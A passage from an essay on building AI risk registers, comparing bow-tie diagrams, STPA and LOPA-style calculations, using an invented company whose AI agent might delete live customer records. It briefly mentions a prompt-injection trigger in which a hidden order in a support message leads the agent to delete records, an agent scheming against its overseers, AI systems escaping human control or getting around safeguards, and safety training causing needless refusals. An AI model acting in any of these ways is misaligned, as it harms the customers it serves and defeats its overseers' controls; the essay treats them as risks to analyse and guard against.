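The main objection to listing such drivers among the risks is that a driver has no likelihood of harm apart from the events it contributes to. In the formula, r1 and r0 are the rates of a particular event. Without an event, only p is left, and it measures only how common the driver is. For example, competition to release a chess program is unlikely to hurt anyone, however intense it is. Competition between developers of advanced AI is also already happening, so it would distort a likelihood ranking in the same way as Hillson's causes. At least one expert survey has nevertheless given competitive dynamics its own score.

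Some people who favour the structural view accept much of this. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, describes structure as a way of looking at any risk. On that view, it is better to ask how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures, and it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. In a later comment, a co-author called the whole abstraction mostly unnecessary, because harm often comes from a mixture of bad intentions, incompetence and incentives.

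Ord shows that the size of a risk driver can be estimated. Existential risks are those that threaten to destroy humanity or its long-term potential, and he puts their total at about one in six over the next century. He estimates that this total would fall by about a tenth of its value, or one chance in sixty, if war between great powers were impossible. The risk from asteroids is far below 1%, so preventing such a war might do more good than tracking asteroids, even though he classes the war as a risk factor and the asteroid as a risk. These are one person's guesses, but they measure war and asteroids in the same way, by how much the total would fall without each.

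Ord also calls this way of thinking dangerous. Almost anything worthwhile, such as better education, might reduce existential risk a little. People could use that as a reason to work on popular causes and neglect the specific risks that few others are working on.

The objection is right about the likelihood column, but it doesn't show that governments should ignore drivers. A ministry can make an official responsible for the effects of competition without treating competition as an event. Acting on a driver may also reduce risks nobody has thought to list, which a safeguard designed for one event is less likely to do.

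The size of the benefit is much harder to estimate. Nobody has observed the same AI industry with and without competition, so nobody has measured r1 and r0. The ministry could start by measuring something narrower, such as how often developers shorten a safety test before a release and how many faults they miss as a result. It would also have to consider what people would lose without the driver, since competition can lower prices and a useful product is supposed to have many users. Requiring a test before release might therefore be better than trying to end the competition, because companies could still compete but could not gain time by skipping the test.

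## Missing and failed safeguards

People often mistake a missing safeguard for the cause of an accident. If the invented company's agent deleted its customer records, investigators would probably report that nobody had to approve the command. That would be true, but the agent would have caused the deletion, not the lack of an approval step.

Safety engineers use bow-tie diagrams to separate the two. The standard guide is *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American engineering organisation, and the Energy Institute, a British professional body. It traces the earliest known mention of the method to notes from the chemical company ICI for a lecture at the University of Queensland. Shell was the first major company to adopt the method fully, and airlines, mines and hospitals now use it too. In interviews for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), developers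 of AI agents drew bow-ties of their own products.

### The example as a bow-tie diagram

The team starts with the hazard, which is the agent's power to change live data. It writes the event, the deletion of live records, in the middle of the page. Triggers go on the left and harms on the right, each with a line to the event, and safeguards go on the lines. The result looks like a bow tie with the event as the knot. The company's diagram might have four lines:

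| Side | Trigger or harm | Safeguard on the line |
|---|---|---|
| Left | The agent misreads a task and sends a destructive command | Approval step |
| Left | A stranger hides an order to delete records in a support message, and the agent sends the command | Approval step |
| Right | Customers lose their records permanently | Tested backup |
| Right | Customers miss deliveries while the records are gone | Delivery list exported every morning |

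Either trigger can lead to the event, and the event can lead to either harm. The approval step is a preventive safeguard, and the backup and the delivery list are limiting safeguards. The company has none of these yet, so nothing interrupts the lines from the triggers to the harms.

The standard diagram has no box for a driver that only makes a trigger more frequent, so the team would have to write "unclear instructions" beside the first trigger or keep it in the register.

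### Why a failed safeguard is not a trigger

The UK's Civil Aviation Authority says that people drawing bow-ties very often list the failure of a safeguard as a trigger. Its example is a runway incursion, in which an aircraft is on a runway when it shouldn't be. A stop bar is a row of red lights where pilots must wait before entering the runway. Someone might list "failure to stop at the stop bar" as the trigger, but the lights are there to prevent an incursion that has already begun to develop for another reason, and their failure lets it continue. The Authority suggests looking for the actual cause, such as a crew that did not follow air traffic control's instructions.

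*Bow Tie Methodology*, a guide from Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority, has the same rule in five words: "Causes are not control failures."

A team can test an entry by asking whether it would cause the event if nothing else went wrong. The team has to assume there are no safeguards, because a working approval step would otherwise stop a destructive command and make it fail the test. With no safeguards, a destructive command deletes live records, so it passes. A missing approval step fails the test, because an agent that sends only correct commands could run for years without approval and never delete the wrong records.

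Sometimes a risk needs two causes at once. For example, the agent might delete live records only if someone gives it a vague request to clear the test data and the live database has a nearly identical name. The Australian guide recommends combining such causes into one trigger. In this case, the trigger would be "the agent follows a vague instruction and clears the live database instead of the test one".

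If the team treated a missing safeguard, such as "nobody approves commands", as a trigger, it would get its own line to the event, and the team would have to find a safeguard against not having a safeguard. The extra line would also wrongly suggest another way to lose the records, when every deletion on it would already be on one of the other lines. A safeguard's failure rate does affect the risk, but it belongs on the line that the safeguard is supposed to block.

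The Civil Aviation Authority's corrected example may still treat a failed safeguard as a trigger. Controllers issue clearances to keep aircraft apart, so a clearance is arguably a safeguard too, and a crew that ignores one has defeated it. A better trigger might be "the crew taxis towards the runway, believing it may enter". A team can apply the rule only after deciding what counts as normal operation and what counts as protection, and two careful teams could decide differently.

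### What counts as a safeguard

In *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a paper about the CCPS and Energy Institute book, Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018) describe a drilling contractor's diagram with 20 preventive safeguards and 32 limiting ones. They warn that numbers like these can persuade managers that an accident is impossible. Under the book's rules, each safeguard must be effective, independent and auditable, which usually leaves one to five on each line from a trigger.

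"Effective" means that the safeguard can stop the trigger completely when it works, even if it sometimes fails. An active safeguard also has to detect the problem, decide what to do and act. An email telling an engineer that the agent has just run a command provides only detection. With an approval step, the system holds the command until the engineer has judged it, then runs or discards it.

A safeguard is independent if neither the trigger nor the failure of another safeguard disables it. The Australian guide gives the example of a system that runs on engine power, which can't protect against engine failure. A backup that the agent can also delete has the same flaw. A second copy of the agent's model that reviews its commands may not be independent either, because it may misread the same phrase. A safeguard is auditable if someone can check that it works, for instance by restoring the backup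 to a spare machine.

Training, staff competence and maintenance don't qualify as safeguards, although people often want to include them on the diagram. For example, even a well-trained engineer can't stop a command that the system never shows to anyone. Johnson and colleagues treat all three as support for the safeguards and would leave most such items in the organisation's general safety procedures.

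### Absent, unfit and degraded safeguards

"Missing safeguard" can mean a safeguard that is absent, unfit or degraded, and each needs a different repair. If a company has no approval step, someone has to build one. The step is unfit if it shows the engineer only the first line of each command, because even an alert engineer can't see what the rest would delete. Someone then has to redesign it. A well-designed step has degraded if it depends on one engineer who checks two hundred commands a day, and the company has to restore it by sharing out the work.

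Johnson and colleagues recommend colouring each safeguard on the diagram by its condition:

| Colour | Condition | Possible case at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Green | In place and effective | Engineers check a manageable number of commands |
| Yellow | In place but working below its intended level | One engineer checks two hundred a day |
| Red | Not in place or not available | Nobody has built an approval step |
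| White | No information | There is a backup, but nobody has tried to restore it |
| Black | Switched off | Someone disabled approvals during a busy week |

They prefer colours to numerical scores because scoring takes a lot of work and people may game it. But the colours show only a safeguard's condition. The paper distinguishes this from inherent strength, which is how effective a safeguard is when it works as designed. The approval step that shows one line of each command could be in perfect condition and appear green. A team therefore has to ask whether the design could stop the trigger before asking whether the safeguard is working.

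A degradation factor is a condition that weakens a safeguard, such as the engineer's workload. Workload is a risk driver, but it acts only through the approval step, so the team attaches it to that step instead of drawing a line from it to the event. The Australian guide calls these conditions "defeating factors" and points out that they can't cause the event themselves.

A degradation control counters a degradation factor. One example is a daily limit on how many commands one person may check. Johnson and colleagues use the example of a storage tank that has an alarm and an automatic cut-off to prevent overfilling. The cut-off might fail because nobody inspects it, or because a technician reconnects it incorrectly after maintenance. An inspection schedule addresses the lack of inspection, while staff competence and a written procedure for checking the cut-off address the incorrect reconnection.

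One factor can weaken many safeguards at once. CCPS and Energy Institute give underfunding and delayed maintenance as examples. If the invented company cut its engineering staff, approvals would become hastier and the backup tests might stop in the same month. A diagram that still showed both safeguards as green would make the company look safer than it was.

### What "lack of human oversight" leaves out

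The entry "lack of human oversight" could appear in the risk register of almost any organisation that uses AI, and it doesn't name an event. The event would be a deletion at the invented company, the wrong dose reaching a patient at a hospital, and the unfair rejection of loan applicants at a bank.

An entry for missing oversight doesn't identify a line on the diagram either. At the company, oversight could mean approving commands before they run, which would prevent a deletion, or watching for missing records afterwards, which could only help to limit the harm. A manager could close the entry by hiring someone to read the agent's logs once a week, even though the agent could still delete the database between reviews.

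The wording also implies that human review is the right remedy. A pharmacist who checks each dose can catch a wrong one, but a bank employee who reviews rejected applications one at a time may find each decision defensible and never notice that the model rejects one ethnic group more often. The bank should compare rejection rates across groups instead. If an agent sends hundreds of commands a minute, no person can keep up, and an automatic limit on deletions would be better. If the invented company doesn't need the agent to delete anything, it could withdraw that permission and would have no deletions to oversee.

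An entry would be more useful if it said what is missing and where, for example: "Nobody has to approve a command from the agent before it deletes live records." The entry's owner could then compare an approval step with the alternatives.

### The case for listing inadequate safeguards as risk sources

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) covers general-purpose AI and is meant for people writing technical standards, particularly to support the EU AI Act. Its catalogue labels each item as either a risk source or a risk management measure. It uses ISO's definition of a risk source and explicitly allows inadequate safeguards to count as one.

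Many entries in AI risk frameworks describe missing or failed safeguards. For example, tests for dangerous capabilities may miss some of them. Auditors may lack the skills or staff for a rigorous test, or may have to keep their findings private. A developer may collect training data without adequate quality control.

There are good reasons for including weak tests in the list. A weak test helps cause the harm, since a developer who trusts it may release a model that a better test would have stopped. The authors also argue that the hardest part of identifying risks is making sure that none are missed. They intend the list as a checklist and consider completeness more important than organisation. A team that believes in its tests is unlikely to think of their faults unprompted. A bow-tie wouldn't necessarily help the team find them. CCPS and the Energy Institute say that the method is not for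 finding hazards and that a team should identify them before using it.

Much of the disagreement is about terminology. The bow-tie rule limits what can be a trigger, but "risk source" is a much broader term, so Gipiškis and colleagues could accept the rule and keep every entry in their catalog.

This breadth causes a problem in their own bow-tie example, where the event is an AI model providing instructions for making a bioweapon. The two possible causes they give are dangerous training data and a lack of fine-tuning before release (further training, which developers often use to teach a model to refuse harmful requests). Neither passes the test, because a model could have both problems and still not provide instructions until someone asked for them. The request is the trigger, the dangerous knowledge is part of the hazard, and the absent fine-tuning is a missing safeguard.

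The safeguards are also harder to place in the diagram without the request. The diagram puts customer identity checks and output censoring on the right-hand side, among the measures that act after the event. But identity checks could stop a dangerous customer from making the request, and censoring could block the answer before it arrived. Both would prevent the event as the paper defines it. A developer who followed the diagram might conclude that it had few safeguards on the left besides data filtering and adversarial testing, and testing finds weaknesses without blocking any requests.

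The catalogue gives standards writers a thorough list of ways protection can fail, but a company can't copy that list into its risk register as it stands. The company first has to identify the event that each weak safeguard was supposed to prevent or limit. This is probably consistent with the catalogue's intended use, since it leaves the analysis of likelihood and severity to its users.

### Leveson's case for inadequate control as the cause

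Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects more fundamentally that bow-ties reduce accidents to straight chains of causes and omit the most important ones. She calls them "the least powerful and least useful modeling and diagramming language available" in her summary of a 2019 paper, posted on *Nancy's White Papers*, a page of her shorter works.

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, proposes treating safety as a problem of control. An organisation sets limits on how a system may behave, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor, and people and machines enforce them. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, whether a part breaks or every part works as its designers intended. On this view, it makes little sense to separate inadequate control from the "real" cause of an accident.

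Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warmed it with a liquid called ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene couldn't react with the catalyst, the material that speeds up the intended reaction. That had been true of an earlier catalyst, but the composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. The two reacted, produced gas and raised the pressure. An automatic protection system then did exactly what its designers intended and closed the route to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

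Under the bow-tie rule, the reaction was the trigger and the venting was an unfit safeguard. Closing the route to the flare would not have caused an explosion by itself, since without the reaction there would have been little gas to trap. But a team drawing the diagram beforehand might well have missed the danger. The protection system belonged to a different event, liquid entering the flare, and would have looked sound there. Nothing in the drawing prompts a team to check whether a safeguard on one diagram can disable a safeguard on another. Applying the independence rule across diagrams might prompt that check.

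Leveson's method for finding such problems is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the dangerous states that could lead to them. STPA calls these states "hazards", although they are closer to what a bow-tie diagram calls the event. The analysts then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, through which actions and using what information. Next they look for control actions that could be unsafe and work out why someone might take them.

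*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists the ways an action can be unsafe, and they apply to the engineer who can reject the agent's commands. The engineer might fail to reject a destructive command, reject one needed to stop a fault from spreading, or reject a command too late, after it has run. The engineer might also suspend the agent but let it resume too soon.

For the first of these, the analysts might find that the approval screen shows only the agent's summary, "clear old test accounts", and not the name of the database. The engineer approves what looks like a sensible request, and the agent clears the live database because the names are similar, even though everyone has followed the procedure. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the method to AI systems that escape human control and makes the same point, that a loss can occur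 while every component works properly.

### How the two methods compare

The best evidence Leveson offers for STPA comes from a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an expert team studied it using HAZOP, an older method that examines possible deviations from normal operation. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a problem with a gas supply valve that later contributed to a fire. An STPA team less than half the size, which didn't know about the fire, found the problem in less than half the time. This result is impressive, but it comes from one plant and compares STPA with HAZOP, not with bow-ties. Leveson says scientific comparisons in this industry are only beginning.

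Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, report that experts still dispute STPA's advantage, and that it may find different causes but not necessarily more. They agree with part of the criticism of bow-ties, which they consider unsuitable for risks with complex interactions, such as those from competition between developers.

CCPS and the Energy Institute reply that a bow-tie assumes nothing about how accidents happen, so a team can base one on the results of Leveson's methods. In a related model, the Swiss cheese model, an accident passes through holes in several layers of protection. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023) that critics of this model have misunderstood it. *Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers* (2024) proposes an extension to the bow-tie diagram.

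The reply from CCPS and the Energy Institute is correct, but it concedes a significant limitation of the bow-tie. If the team first has to find the trapped gas or the misleading summary by another method, it is using the bow-tie more to present an analysis than to do one.

STPA is slow to learn and carry out. Leveson also defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the limits, rather than by the probability and severity of failures. A company using this definition would have nothing to write in the likelihood column, and its directors would need another way to compare the deletion with, say, a data leak. If inadequate control is behind every accident, the owner learns little from seeing it named as the cause without further details.

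STPA does require those details. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) reverses a dangerous state of an AI system into a requirement that safeguards and oversight always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. This requirement is better than "lack of oversight" because it gives a standard to meet and links it to a named danger. It is still too broad to assign to one person, so the later steps of the method have to narrow it.

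Koessler and Schuett advise AI companies to start with bow-ties and use STPA for the complicated parts. That seems right for the invented company. It could draw its four lines in an afternoon and reserve STPA, which takes longer, for the approval step, where a person, an agent and a database all depend on each other's information.

### When the product is itself a safeguard

Suppose a firm sells a filter that removes messages encouraging self-harm from a school's chat service. For the school, the trigger is someone sending such a message, the event is a pupil reading it, and the filter is a preventive safeguard. If the filter fails on a day when nobody sends such a message, the failure harms no pupil.

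The firm can't control who sends messages, and the main thing that can go wrong is that its product stops working. If the firm couldn't list that failure as a risk, its register would be nearly empty. Koessler and Schuett show how such a failure can be listed. The central event in one of their bow-tie diagrams is users getting around a developer's safeguards, such as limits on how much they can use a model. The triggers include opening several accounts and stealing other customers' access keys.

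The filter firm can do the same. Its event would be "the filter stops recognising a type of harmful message", and one trigger would be a faulty update. This passes the test, because a faulty update can cause that event by itself. Testing each update before release would be a preventive safeguard, and switching back to the old version would limit the harm. The filter's failure is then an event in the firm's diagram and a failed safeguard in the school's, and the rule holds within each. But the firm's event harms nobody until a harmful message arrives, so the firm can't estimate its severity without figures that only its customers have. A ministry that combined both registers would also have to avoid counting the same injured pupil twice.

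### When a safeguard creates a new hazard

A filter can also cause harm while it is running. Gipiškis and colleagues describe moderation systems that rate images of women as more sexually suggestive than similar images of men, and so hide posts by women-run businesses. The filter's power to hide posts is the hazard, a wrong rating is the trigger, and the lost customers are the harm. This case needs its own diagram, because if the team recorded it as a "filter failure" on the self-harm diagram, the obvious response would be to make the filter stricter, which might hide even more of these posts.

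Safety training has a similar side effect when it makes a model refuse harmless requests. The catalogue lists this as a risk source and notes that safeguards in general can create risks. STPA also prompts analysts to look for such cases by requiring them to ask what happens when someone takes a protective action as well as when nobody does. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software that uses machine learning, gives the example of a check on a model's outputs that suppresses correct answers. A team that drew only the bow-tie for wrong answers would see that check only as protection.

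The invented company's backup limits the harm from a deletion, but it is also a second copy of every customer's records, which someone could steal. The company needs a new entry for the theft, with the copy as the hazard, and a note linking it to the deletion entry so that nobody solves one problem by worsening the other. Encrypting the copy would make it much less useful to a thief. But if the only engineer with the key left, the company couldn't restore its records, so the encryption would add a degradation factor to the first diagram.

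## Calculating risk when the parts are separate and when they are mixed

A bow-tie diagram shows which safeguards stand between a trigger and a harm, but not how much harm to expect. Chemical companies often estimate this with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method that dates from the 1990s. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes LOPA as a group of paths through a bow-tie. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2001) places it between a purely verbal study of hazards and a full quantitative analysis, which is expensive. LOPA estimates risk only to roughly the nearest factor of ten.

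### The formula and the running example

For a line with two safeguards, the calculation is:

yearly harm = trigger rate × probability that safeguard 1 fails × probability that safeguard 2 fails × loss per event

The trigger rate is how many times a year the trigger occurs. The probability that a safeguard fails is the share of times it doesn't work when needed. Primatech's *Layers of Protection Analysis*, an article from a process-safety consultancy, explains that analysts usually leave out the last factor, the severity of the harm. Instead, they assign the severity to a category, calculate how often the harm would occur, and compare that frequency with the highest they would tolerate for the category. The invented company can include the last factor because it can put a price on its loss.

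Its agent sends 10 destructive commands a year, as calculated earlier. Suppose that each one costs €200,000 if the records are gone for good.

| Safeguards | Calculation | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 × €200,000 | €2,000,000 |
| Approval step that fails 10% of the time | 10 × 0.1 × €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Backup that fails 10% of the time | 10 × 0.1 × €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Both | 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × €200,000 | €20,000 |

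The approval step prevents deletions and the backup only limits their harm, but both have the same effect on the total. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) notes that the two types are numerically indistinguishable in LOPA. Customers could tell the difference, because with only the backup, the agent would still delete live records ten times a year and the company would restore them nine times. The table assigns no loss to those restorations, so it overstates the benefit of the backup.

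The €20,000 is also an average that no single year would match. With both safeguards, the company would permanently lose records about once in ten years, and that year would cost €200,000. A company that couldn't survive such a year should look at the frequency rather than the average.

### Why safeguards multiply and triggers add

Each safeguard acts only on what reaches it. Of the 10 destructive commands a year, the engineer stops nine and one gets through. The backup then fails in one out of ten such deletions. If nobody has built the approval step, its factor is 1 and all 10 commands get through, but the number of commands doesn't increase. Adding a safeguard's failure to the trigger rate would also mix units, because "10 a year" is a rate and "10%" is a share.

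The frequencies of separate triggers for the same event add up. If strangers hid orders in support messages and this caused another two destructive commands a year, the company would start from 12 a year. Chambers, who works for Britain's workplace safety regulator, shows how much it matters to include every trigger. His example is a petrol tank that could overflow and cause an explosion like the one at the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005. Five triggers could cause the overflow, including a sticking gauge and an operator opening the valves to a full tank.

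The worst of these triggers would lead to an explosion about 6 times in a million years, and all five together about 22 times. The target is once in ten million years. An analyst who looked only at the worst trigger would ask for an extra safeguard that fails at most once in 60 demands, but meeting the target for all five requires one that fails at most once in about 220. Chambers had seen many studies that considered only one trigger because the analysts had copied one row from an earlier list of hazards.

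*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses the same addition in a safety case for an AI agent that writes code. It limits the probability of harm without human malice to 1 in 20,000, allowing 1 in 40,000 for the agent's mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for scheming, in which the agent deliberately works against the people in charge of it. Nobody has yet shown that the agent meets these targets.

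Risk drivers change the existing terms in the formula, so they have no term of their own. Clear instructions would cut the trigger rate from 10 to 2, which would reduce the loss with both safeguards from €20,000 to €4,000. An engineer's heavy workload makes the approval step more likely to fail, and merging the national databases raises the loss per event.

### Two errors in a mixed list

Suppose the company estimates how much it could lose in a year for each row of its flat list. It assigns €2,000,000 to the deletion of live records. It assigns the same amount to the missing backup and to the missing approval step, since the agent could delete records ten times without that step. The three rows add up to €6,000,000, but they all describe the same ten deletions, which can cost the company only €2,000,000 in total.

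Many registers never add up their rows, so this error may not produce a false total, but it can still distort the ranking. The three rows would take the first three places, and a possible data leak worth €1,500,000 would rank fourth, although it is the company's second-largest risk.

The other error is to add up the savings from each safeguard. The approval step alone would cut the loss from €2,000,000 to €200,000, saving €1,800,000, and the backup alone would save the same amount. A manager who added the two would report savings of €3,600,000, which is more than the original €2,000,000 loss.

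Together, the approval step and the backup save €1,980,000 a year. Whichever is added first saves €1,800,000 a year, and the second saves €180,000 of the remaining €200,000. If the company already has an approval step, it should therefore compare the cost of a backup with €180,000 a year, not €1,800,000.

People sometimes want to divide the credit fairly, for example to explain why a risk has changed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this with Shapley values, a game theory method that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. In the example, each safeguard would get the average of €1,800,000 and €180,000, which is €990,000, and the two shares add up to the total. The paper's own factors multiply, so it uses logarithms, which give a tenfold change the same credit in any order. This works well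 for explaining a past change, but the decision to buy the next safeguard still depends on the €180,000.

Separating the parts doesn't prevent all double counting. Chambers and Pearson reviewed calculations that British fuel sites submitted after Buncefield. Some sites argued that because few people worked there, probably nobody would be near an explosion. They then used the same low staffing to argue that an explosion would probably not kill anyone who was near it.

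The invented company could make a similar mistake a year after adding the approval step, when its records would show about one deletion. If an analyst used that number as the trigger rate and multiplied it by 10% for the approval step, they would count the step's effect twice and the estimated loss would be ten times too low. The trigger rate has to include the commands that the engineer rejected.

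### When safeguards don't fail independently

The €20,000 assumes that each safeguard fails at the same rate whatever else is happening. But if the agent takes on more work, the queue of commands waiting for review grows, and the engineer starts to hurry. If the approval step then fails 30% of the time, the loss with both safeguards triples:

10 × 0.3 × 0.1 × €200,000 = €60,000

This calculation keeps the number of destructive commands at 10. A busier agent would probably send more of them, so the same cause would raise two factors.

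A shared cause can also disable both safeguards. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, gives this possibility its own term. If c is the probability that a shared cause disables both, and p1 and p2 are the probabilities that each fails when it doesn't, then:

probability that both fail = c + (1 − c) × p1 × p2

Suppose that 2% of the time the agent runs under an administrator's account, which lets it skip the approval step and erase the backup. The probability that both safeguards fail is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 3%, and the expected loss is €59,600, almost as much as with the long queues. This problem is much harder to notice, because someone who tested each safeguard separately would find that it failed about 12% of the time instead of 10%, and would probably not be alarmed.

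Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the extremes with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, all ten techniques would fail together once in ten billion cases. If the techniques always failed together, they would do so in one case out of ten, and a single technique with a 1% failure rate would be better than all ten. They then compare seven ways of training or designing AI systems to be safe, and tentatively conclude that these share many failure conditions, such as a sudden jump in what AI systems can do. Their comparison is theoretical, so it gives no figure for the overlap.

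People often overestimate how much protection a second person adds. At one fuel site, an operator read the level in a tank and a colleague checked it by dipping the tank. The site claimed that each made an error once in a thousand times, and multiplied the two rates to get one in a million. Chambers and Pearson objected that two people who work together tend to make related errors, so the second check might add little or nothing. Similarly, if a misleading summary of the agent's command leads one engineer to approve the command, a second engineer who sees the same summary will probably approve it too.

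To be cautious, Primatech recommends counting only one of the safeguards that a shared cause could disable. If their failure rates differ, analysts may choose the one that fails most often. The invented company would put its loss at €200,000 until it had checked what the agent's account could do. That figure is probably too high, but checking the account takes little work, and the company could return to the lower figure afterwards.

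According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), people who protect AI systems often recommend layers of safeguards without estimating how much each layer reduces risk.

### Proposals for AI

Engineers in the nuclear and space industries use a more detailed method, probabilistic risk assessment. They divide a possible accident into steps, estimate the probability of each, and combine the results. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for general-purpose AI. An assessor starts with what a model can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and traces how each could lead to harm in society. Because there is little historical data, the assessor chooses broad ranges for likelihood and severity, such as bands that each span a factor of ten, and records the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

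*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying how often a sequence of events begins, the probability that it runs to the end, and the harm that results. This is close to the LOPA formula. The analyst chooses a scenario and first estimates each number without AI. Experts then judge how much each number would change if attackers had an AI model with a certain score on a test. The experts give ranges, and a computer draws thousands of combinations from them to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

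The companion study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied this method to nine types of cyberattack. The experts estimated the chance that each step would succeed if the previous one had, so the analysts could multiply the figures without assuming that the steps were independent. With the AI models available in October 2025, estimated yearly losses were higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. Estimated losses from phishing by amateurs increased the most.

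The estimates fell for the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because AI tools were expected to hinder skilled attackers. But most of the estimates came from a language model playing five different experts, and its ranges were narrower than those in the starting figures. This lowered the averages, so the method caused at least some of the fall.

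Nine human experts also gave estimates for ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the quantities magnifies these gaps, so if the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each 70% lower, their product would be 97% lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the language model's. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and that seems right when the choice of estimator matters this much. The risk models are more useful for showing which factor people disagree about.

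Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, separate the parts in a formula for AI agents, which they say prevents double counting. The formula is a fraction. The numerator contains everything that makes an attack more likely or its consequences worse. The denominator is the effect of the safeguards, measured as the probability of catastrophe without them divided by the probability with them. For the invented company with both safeguards, the denominator would be 100.

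In a simulated warehouse robot, safeguards reduced the probability of a catastrophe once a fault had entered the system from roughly 77% to 51%, a factor of only about 1.5. The robot's final risk score was 2,563,283. Despite its apparent precision, this score is useful only for comparisons within the same model, because it comes from default values and doesn't represent money or injuries. Karim and colleagues warn that analysts must model overlapping safeguards together.

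There is still no agreed method for calculating AI risk. Jackson and colleagues report from a workshop of 22 experts that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, and that this is rarely justified. Checking the assumption becomes harder as a model grows, because five inputs form 10 pairs that might be related and ten inputs form 45. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term.

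Even a probability can be unclear if it is given without a period or a number of uses. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that harm may be very unlikely in one interaction with an AI system and very likely over a year. The invented agent has a 0.1% chance of sending a destructive command in any one task, but over 10,000 tasks it is almost certain to send at least one. If a register lists only a probability, readers can't tell which of these it refers to, whereas a yearly rate makes the period clear.

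### Why nobody knows the failure rates well

The 10% failure rates in the example are invented, and a company would struggle to find the real ones. If its agent sends 10 destructive commands a year, an approval step that fails 10% of the time has about a one in three chance of letting none through that year. The company might then believe that the step never fails. It could learn more by adding 300 harmless test commands to the queue. If the engineer approved 30, the true rate would probably lie between 7% and 14%, provided the engineer didn't know about the test and wasn't paying extra attention.

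Other difficulties are specific to AI. An engineer can estimate the reliability of a power grid from the known failure rates of its transformers and breakers, but Wisakanto and colleagues explain that nobody can divide a neural network into parts in this way. Developers also keep changing their models, so a failure rate measured on one version may not apply to a later one. A capable system might also get around a safeguard in ways that nobody had tested. Ziosi and colleagues add that the technology is changing so fast that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus.

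Public information about attacks is also one-sided. Murray and colleagues found that attackers reveal little about their failures, while victims can report only the attacks they detect and may keep quiet to protect their reputation. To calculate a safeguard's failure rate, an analyst needs to know how often it worked as well as how often it failed.

Older industries have had similar problems. One engineer told the reviewers of the fuel sites that his company had always used certain error rates and he didn't know where they came from. Chambers and Pearson also warn that two sources may agree only because one copied the other. But the fuel industry has a useful convention for weak evidence. In Chambers's example, the site may not claim that an alarm or an automatic cut-off fails less than 10% of the time unless the device meets a recognised standard. An AI company could adopt the same limit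 for any safeguard it hasn't tested, although a filter facing determined attackers may well fail more than 10% of the time.

### What a register without numbers can keep

A company without reliable rates can still use the structure of the formula by giving each event one entry, listing all its triggers, and recording the safeguards there without scoring them as risks. The entry should also note when two safeguards depend on the same person, account or model. Jackson and colleagues and Murray and colleagues both argue that building a risk model is useful even before anyone adds numbers. Building one reveals assumptions and missing evidence, and shows which step is necessary for an attack or accident to happen.

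The multiplication can survive too, if the likelihood bands are each ten times as wide as the next. A safeguard that stops about nine cases in ten then moves the entry down by one band:

| Safeguards that fail independently | Permanent loss of customer records |
|---|---|
| None | About ten times a year |
| One | About once a year |
| Two | About once in ten years |

A missing safeguard doesn't change the entry, so nobody is tempted to give it its own likelihood. The method works with the common scale from 1 ("rare") to 5 ("almost certain") only if the company has defined the scale so that each step multiplies the likelihood by the same factor. Otherwise, moving from 5 to 4 could mean almost any reduction in likelihood.

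The hard part is deciding how many bands to move the entry. If the team isn't sure whether the approval step and the backup could fail for the same reason, it should move the entry down one band and find out what the agent's account can delete.

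## How AI risk catalogues and expert surveys mix the parts

A company starting a risk register for its AI systems may well copy its headings from a published list. One of the largest is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of 1,725 risks that researchers collected from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted under 24 headings, called subdomains. Several members of the team have since asked experts to score these subdomains, and some also helped search American government documents for them. If a subdomain names a driver or a missing safeguard instead of a risk, both sets of results mix it in with the risks.

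### Two ways of classifying AI risks

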